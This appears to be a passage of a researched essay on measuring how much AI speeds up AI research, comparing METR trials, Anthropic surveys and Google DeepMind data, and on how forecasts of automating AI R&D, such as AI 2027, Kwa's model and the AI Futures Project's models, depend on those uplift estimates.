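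This is evidence against inferring research speed from the share of code that AI writes, because that share was high at both companies. People at Google DeepMind still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, leaving about 12% that AI made without them. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August. Code changes and research tasks are different units, so these figures don't show that Anthropic delegates twice as much, but differences in delegation might explain part of the gap.

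AI may still have been helping Google DeepMind's researchers. With Greenblatt's weights and compute on its old trend, an uplift of 1.3 makes overall progress only 1.1 times as fast, and an uplift of 1.6 makes it 1.2 times as fast. An index could easily fail to detect a change that small at another company, since METR's interval for Anthropic runs from 1.5 to 2.8 even with detailed internal data.

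The essay *My picture of the present in AI* similarly estimates that engineering 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress only 1.15 or 1.2 times as fast. It also guesses that Google DeepMind gained much less than its main rivals, because its models were substantially worse at coding and at working as agents and the company probably used them less well. The essay adds that DeepMind's gain could be larger if most of its staff were actually using Anthropic's models.

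Other companies may have sped up less than Anthropic, which could also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes every developer's models. METR's own explanations instead concern how well the index measures Anthropic.

Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind gave a different impression a month later. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains.

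The company may have started to benefit from newer models after it wrote the October report, or nothing may have changed. If research is getting harder, AI could be doing a lot of the work while progress continues at its old rate. An executive could then truthfully call AI a major factor even though the index shows no acceleration. In that case, Google DeepMind's researchers would have a real uplift that Cotra's method can't detect, because it starts from a change in the pace of progress.

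## How forecasts of AI research have used the productivity evidence

Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research depend on an estimate of how much it already helps researchers. In the main forecasts from April 2025 to July 2026, that estimate came mostly from judgment and staff surveys. METR published its first trial in July 2025, after AI 2027 came out. Later forecasters mainly used METR's trials to justify discounting the surveys or to set a lower bound.

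### AI 2027

AI 2027 is an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. One of its supplements, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when a company would have a "superhuman coder". This term means an AI that the company could use 5% of its computing power to run as 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, with each copy working 30 times as fast as its best engineer.

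Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and copilots of 2022 to 2024 made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster, and that AI able to saturate RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, would make it 5% to 60% faster. Lifland roughly agreed. They assumed that algorithms supplied half of all progress, so even the 60% figure would make overall progress only 30% faster.

Lifland and Jurkovic also suggested that a 50% gain in researchers' productivity might make algorithmic progress only 15% faster, because compute would limit progress. In a Cobb-Douglas function with fixed compute, this implies a labor weight of about 0.34, well below the 0.55 that Greenblatt later used.

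The same scenario assumed much larger speedups for later AI. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimated that a superhuman coder would speed up algorithmic progress to 5 times its pace without AI, and that an AI matching the best human researchers would speed it up to 25 times. They based these estimates on their own reasoning and on asking AI researchers about hypothetical situations. They thought coding would be around 100 times as fast, but experiments would still take time to run.

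They expected people alone to need about four years to get from the first of these AIs to the second. If the speedup from AI rises smoothly from 5x to 25x along the way, the work takes about five months. If the speedup starts at 2x, it takes about ten months.

A forecast also depends on how it interpolates between two estimates of the speedup from AI. If AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast today and a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, Lifland and Jurkovic meant their model to give a speedup of 1.87 halfway to the superhuman coder, but a bug in their code made it 3.06. They later estimated that the bug had made their median date for a superhuman coder about nine months earlier. A good trial at the halfway point could have distinguished 1.87 from 3.06, even if it provided no evidence about the endpoint.

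### The longer forecast of December 2025

Five months after METR published the slowdown result, the same forecasting group released a new model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The group now predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than in its previous forecast, largely because it expected less help from AI before that point.

The group says that better modeling changed its views more than new evidence did. It cites the trial in a footnote, as a reason to be cautious about an Anthropic survey in which researchers reported productivity gains of more than 100%.

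With Lifland's estimates, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from modeling AI as speeding up research less along the way. The old model left out diminishing returns, so if AI doubled the speed of software research, progress stayed twice as fast forever. It also overestimated the speedup from AI that was only partway to automating coding, and the bug caused about half of that error. Slower growth in compute and staff, the addition of experiment compute to the model, and new estimates of how AI capabilities were growing each added about a year.

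The model's median parallel coding uplift for current tools was 1.8. The model takes the square root of this to get a serial uplift of 1.34. A modeler who entered a trial's speedup factor as parallel uplift would understate AI's effect, because the model would reduce that factor to its square root.

This number had little effect on the model's predicted date for full automation, which depended mostly on METR's time horizon. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. Nobody knows how long it would have to be for AI to replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo wrote that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if someone had run a good study of it every six months for the past few years.

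The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), had no such study to draw on and raised the estimate of current coding uplift "due to passage of time".

### A simpler model with two sensitive parameters

In February 2026, Kwa published a model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes it. Software efficiency, S, improves at the rate

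S′ = [L / (1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. People work only on the remaining tasks, so automating half the tasks has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labor and compute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Kwa put f between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which implies a parallel uplift of 1.33 to 2. He called his parameter values "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. He listed randomized trials, agent transcripts and surveys of lab employees as ways to improve the estimate of f.

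The other important parameter is how much better AI has to get to automate more tasks. In Kwa's model, the odds f / (1 − f) rise with effective compute, C × S. Kwa's starting assumptions have compute growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency 5-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold. If that pace continued, the time until f reached 99% would be

years = d × ln[99 × (1 − f) / f] / ln 13

Here d measures how hard automation is, and Kwa put it between 1.5 and 4.2. This shortcut leaves out both the acceleration from AI and the later slowdown in compute growth, but it can be done by hand:

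| Parallel uplift in January 2026 | d = 1.5 | d = 2.85 | d = 4.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 3.3 years | 6.3 years | 9.3 years |
| 2 | 2.7 years | 5.1 years | 7.5 years |

Raising uplift from 1.33 to 2, with d at its middle value, brings the date forward by about 14 months, from spring 2032 to early 2031. Moving d across its range changes the date by five or six years. METR reports a similar pattern from the full simulation. There, d and β delayed automation the most, and the other parameters had modest effects. The simulation's median date was in 2032.

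METR's lowest estimate from the late-2025 repeat, a factor of 1.04, would push the date back only to late 2034 with the middle value of d. The slowdown from the first trial doesn't fit the model, because a factor of 0.84 would mean that AI had automated minus 19% of the work.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the December model, preferred to base forecasts on coding uplift. It published a version with only three parameters: today's uplift, how fast it is growing, and the uplift at which AI could replace a company's programmers. In this version, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, so an uplift of 2 becomes 3 after one doubling and 5 after two.

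Kokotajlo's median estimate of current uplift was 2. He treated METR's 1.04 as roughly a lower bound because of the trial's selection effects. He also considered Anthropic's survey answer of 4 and Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for research labor as a whole. For the other two parameters, he chose a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20.

Here is how long the model takes to reach an uplift of 20:

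| Coding uplift in mid-2026 | Doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 months | 44 months | 89 months |
| 2 | 15 months | 21 months | 42 months |
| 4 | 9 months | 13 months | 27 months |

Kokotajlo's values give a date in spring 2028. Replacing his uplift of 2 with the trial's 1.04 moves the date to early 2030, and using the survey's 4 moves it to summer 2027. The final uplift matters much less, since raising it from 20 to 32, the median in the group's full model, delays the date by less than four months.

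The doubling time is the weakest input. It comes largely from two Anthropic surveys seven months apart, in which the typical answer rose from 1.25 to 4, which would be a doubling about every 2 months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. The first survey, of 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, reported a median and the second reported a geometric mean, so the answers aren't fully comparable.

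The group argues that employees' exaggeration would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown. This is true if people overstate the gain by a constant proportion, such as reporting a gain of 50% as 100%. But if they report 1.5 times the true uplift, as developers did in METR's first trial, the true values were 0.83 and 2.7. The first is a slowdown, so the doubling time is undefined. An exponential trend that starts from an uplift close to 1 is unreliable, because a small error in the first survey can change the growth rate enormously.

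### Uplift per point of capability

The July 2026 economics paper asks whether progress in AI could keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers or training compute. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three numbers, and the answer is yes if the product exceeds 1:

- the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which they estimate at about 1
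- the proportional rise in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the number of index points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), which they estimate at 6.5

The middle number therefore has to exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15. They use productivity studies to check whether it does. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. They assume no uplift at that date because estimates at the time were not conclusively positive, citing the slowdown METR found. For 2026 they use the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey, though they consider that figure very likely too high. The gain per point is then ln 4 / 16 = 0.087, or about 9%.

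Starting from the measured 0.84 instead of 1 raises this only to 0.098. Keeping the start at 1 but replacing the fourfold uplift with 1.4, the low end of METR's survey of technical workers, lowers it to 0.021. Uplift would have to be almost 12 to reach the threshold over those 16 points. Anthropic's staff have since informally reported uplift of about that size, but with newer models, which presumably also score higher.

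An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in the seven months between the two Anthropic surveys. If the index rose at 15 points a year, the rate the AI Futures Project uses, the gain was about 0.13 per point, close to the threshold. But this calculation equates researcher uplift with research effort. With a labor weight of one half, the gain would be 0.07 per point.

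### Counting AI's help twice

Today's measured pace of progress already includes any speedup from AI. Suppose models gain 15 points a year on an index and would gain 12.5 without AI tools, so AI makes progress 1.2 times as fast. If a forecaster mistakes 15 for the pace without AI and multiplies it by 1.2, the forecast starts at 18 points a year, which is 20% too fast. If AI had doubled the pace, the same mistake would start the forecast at twice the actual pace.

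The AI Futures Project found a subtle inconsistency in how its own model treated AI's help with research. The model estimated how much effective compute lay behind recent benchmark gains by simulating a history in which only people did research. If AI was already helping, effective compute had grown faster than in that simulation, so the model overestimated how much each increase improved benchmark performance. It then applied this estimate to a simulated future that included AI's help, which made progress look too fast. The group fixed the problem in mid-2026, once it judged that AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

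A similar mistake could reverse the answer in the economics paper. The first of its three numbers uses an estimate of algorithmic progress from 2024, before AI helped much. If a modeler replaced this estimate with a growth rate twice as high, because AI had sped up research, but still counted only people and experiment compute as research effort, the first number would rise from 1 to 2. The threshold for the middle number would fall from 0.154 to 0.077, below the estimate of 0.087. Progress would then appear able to sustain itself, although AI's usefulness had not changed.

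Kwa's model mostly avoids the problem because he set software progress at fivefold a year in January 2026 with AI's current help included, so a higher value of f raises only future progress. If a model instead starts by dividing AI's contribution out of the measured pace, an exaggerated survey answer makes the pace without AI look too slow.

### Whether trials should anchor the forecasts

The best reason to anchor forecasts to trials is that nearly every other input depends on somebody's impression of AI. Participants, economists and machine-learning experts all wrongly expected AI to save time in METR's first trial. A forecast that combines staff surveys with the guesses of well-informed people could repeat their mistake, and agreement among those sources would be only weak evidence that the forecast was right.

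In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd cited the trial as a reason to doubt Anthropic's fourfold figure. Like Greenblatt, he preferred an estimate that labor productivity had increased by a factor of about 1.6, which he estimated would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. He also noted that the survey was informal, and he thought it was biased toward heavy users.

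Others would give the trials little weight because AI has changed so much since they were run. The first trial used models from early 2025, and some forecasts that cite it are about research at the end of the decade. The repeat was more recent, but METR now calls its method unreliable. Kwa inferred a serial uplift above 2 from Anthropic's code output in spring 2026, when the only trial results were far lower.

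These positions conflict less than they seem to. If uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, a trial that correctly measured an uplift factor of 1.2 is consistent with a factor of about 2 a year later. Old trials are therefore still useful for estimating where the trend was and how much people exaggerate the uplift. They are a poor guide to current uplift, and the repeat trial is a poor guide even to uplift at the time it was run, because some developers chose not to take part.

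Trials that compare two AI models would help estimate how fast uplift grows, but they can't supply the doubling time alone, because it also depends on how much the older model sped people up. METR's pilot found that people reached the same result 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one. If the older model made them 1.2 times as fast as working by hand, uplift minus 1 rose almost sixfold. If it made them 3 times as fast, uplift minus 1 rose only 2.2-fold.

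### Predictions and outcomes

So far the forecasts have missed in both directions. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI progress has gone 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Uplift was further behind than the other measures, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how useful AI was when the scenario began. The group compared the scenario's uplift with its own later estimates because nobody had measured the actual uplift inside an AI company. This is a weaker test than comparing a predicted benchmark score with an actual one.

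Two forecasters soon decided that their expectations for 2026 had been too cautious. In February, Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her January 14 predictions about software engineering already felt "much too conservative". Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had expected AI's time horizon to be about 4 times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, but now thought it was around 20 times as long. He also now expected progress in 2026 to be a decent amount faster than in 2025, rather than a bit slower, as he had before.

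Greenblatt's expectation that progress would speed up by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 also looks too low. METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, and if AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, his range corresponds to a labor uplift of 1.4 to 2, compared with 3.8 for METR's estimate. But he could still be nearly right, because including other developers' models lowers METR's estimate to 1.4, which would put the speedup from AI alone at about 1.3.

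In August 2025, forecasters also considered a larger acceleration than the one METR found, with effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median probability was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests). If index points track effective compute, Anthropic had moved about halfway from the old growth rate to the tripled rate by late 2026.

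### Forecasts from 2026 onward

In spring 2026, Todd expected something like artificial general intelligence and an intelligence explosion in 3 to 4 years if existing trends continued, and thought they could come in 1 to 2 years if progress accelerated. One of his tests for an acceleration was whether the next one or two major models would also score above the trend on the capabilities index. On that test, METR's findings at Anthropic support the shorter forecast, though Todd had also warned that unusually large training runs might produce a temporary jump.

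The AI Futures Project forecasts what would happen if companies went as fast as is technically feasible and no government slowed them down. If progress continued at 75% of AI 2027's pace, AI would be able to replace a company's programmers in mid-2027, or in early 2028 at 60% of that pace. One of the three forecasters got a 70% chance from the full model that AI would have this ability by January 2030, then lowered it to 60% to allow for things the model leaves out.

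The three-parameter model gives a much earlier date for an uplift of 20 if it starts from Cotra's November estimate of a labor uplift of perhaps 10. With a doubling every 5 months, uplift reaches 20 in spring 2027. Applying Greenblatt's weights to METR's main estimate gives a starting uplift of 3.8 and a date of early 2028. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute as its researchers got faster, as Tadepalli argues, the uplift was only about 2.1 and the date is summer 2028.

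These are uplifts for research labor as a whole. Coding uplift is probably higher, so the dates may be too late even if the trend holds. All three start from the finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but they differ by more than a year because of different assumptions about compute and how quickly ideas run out.
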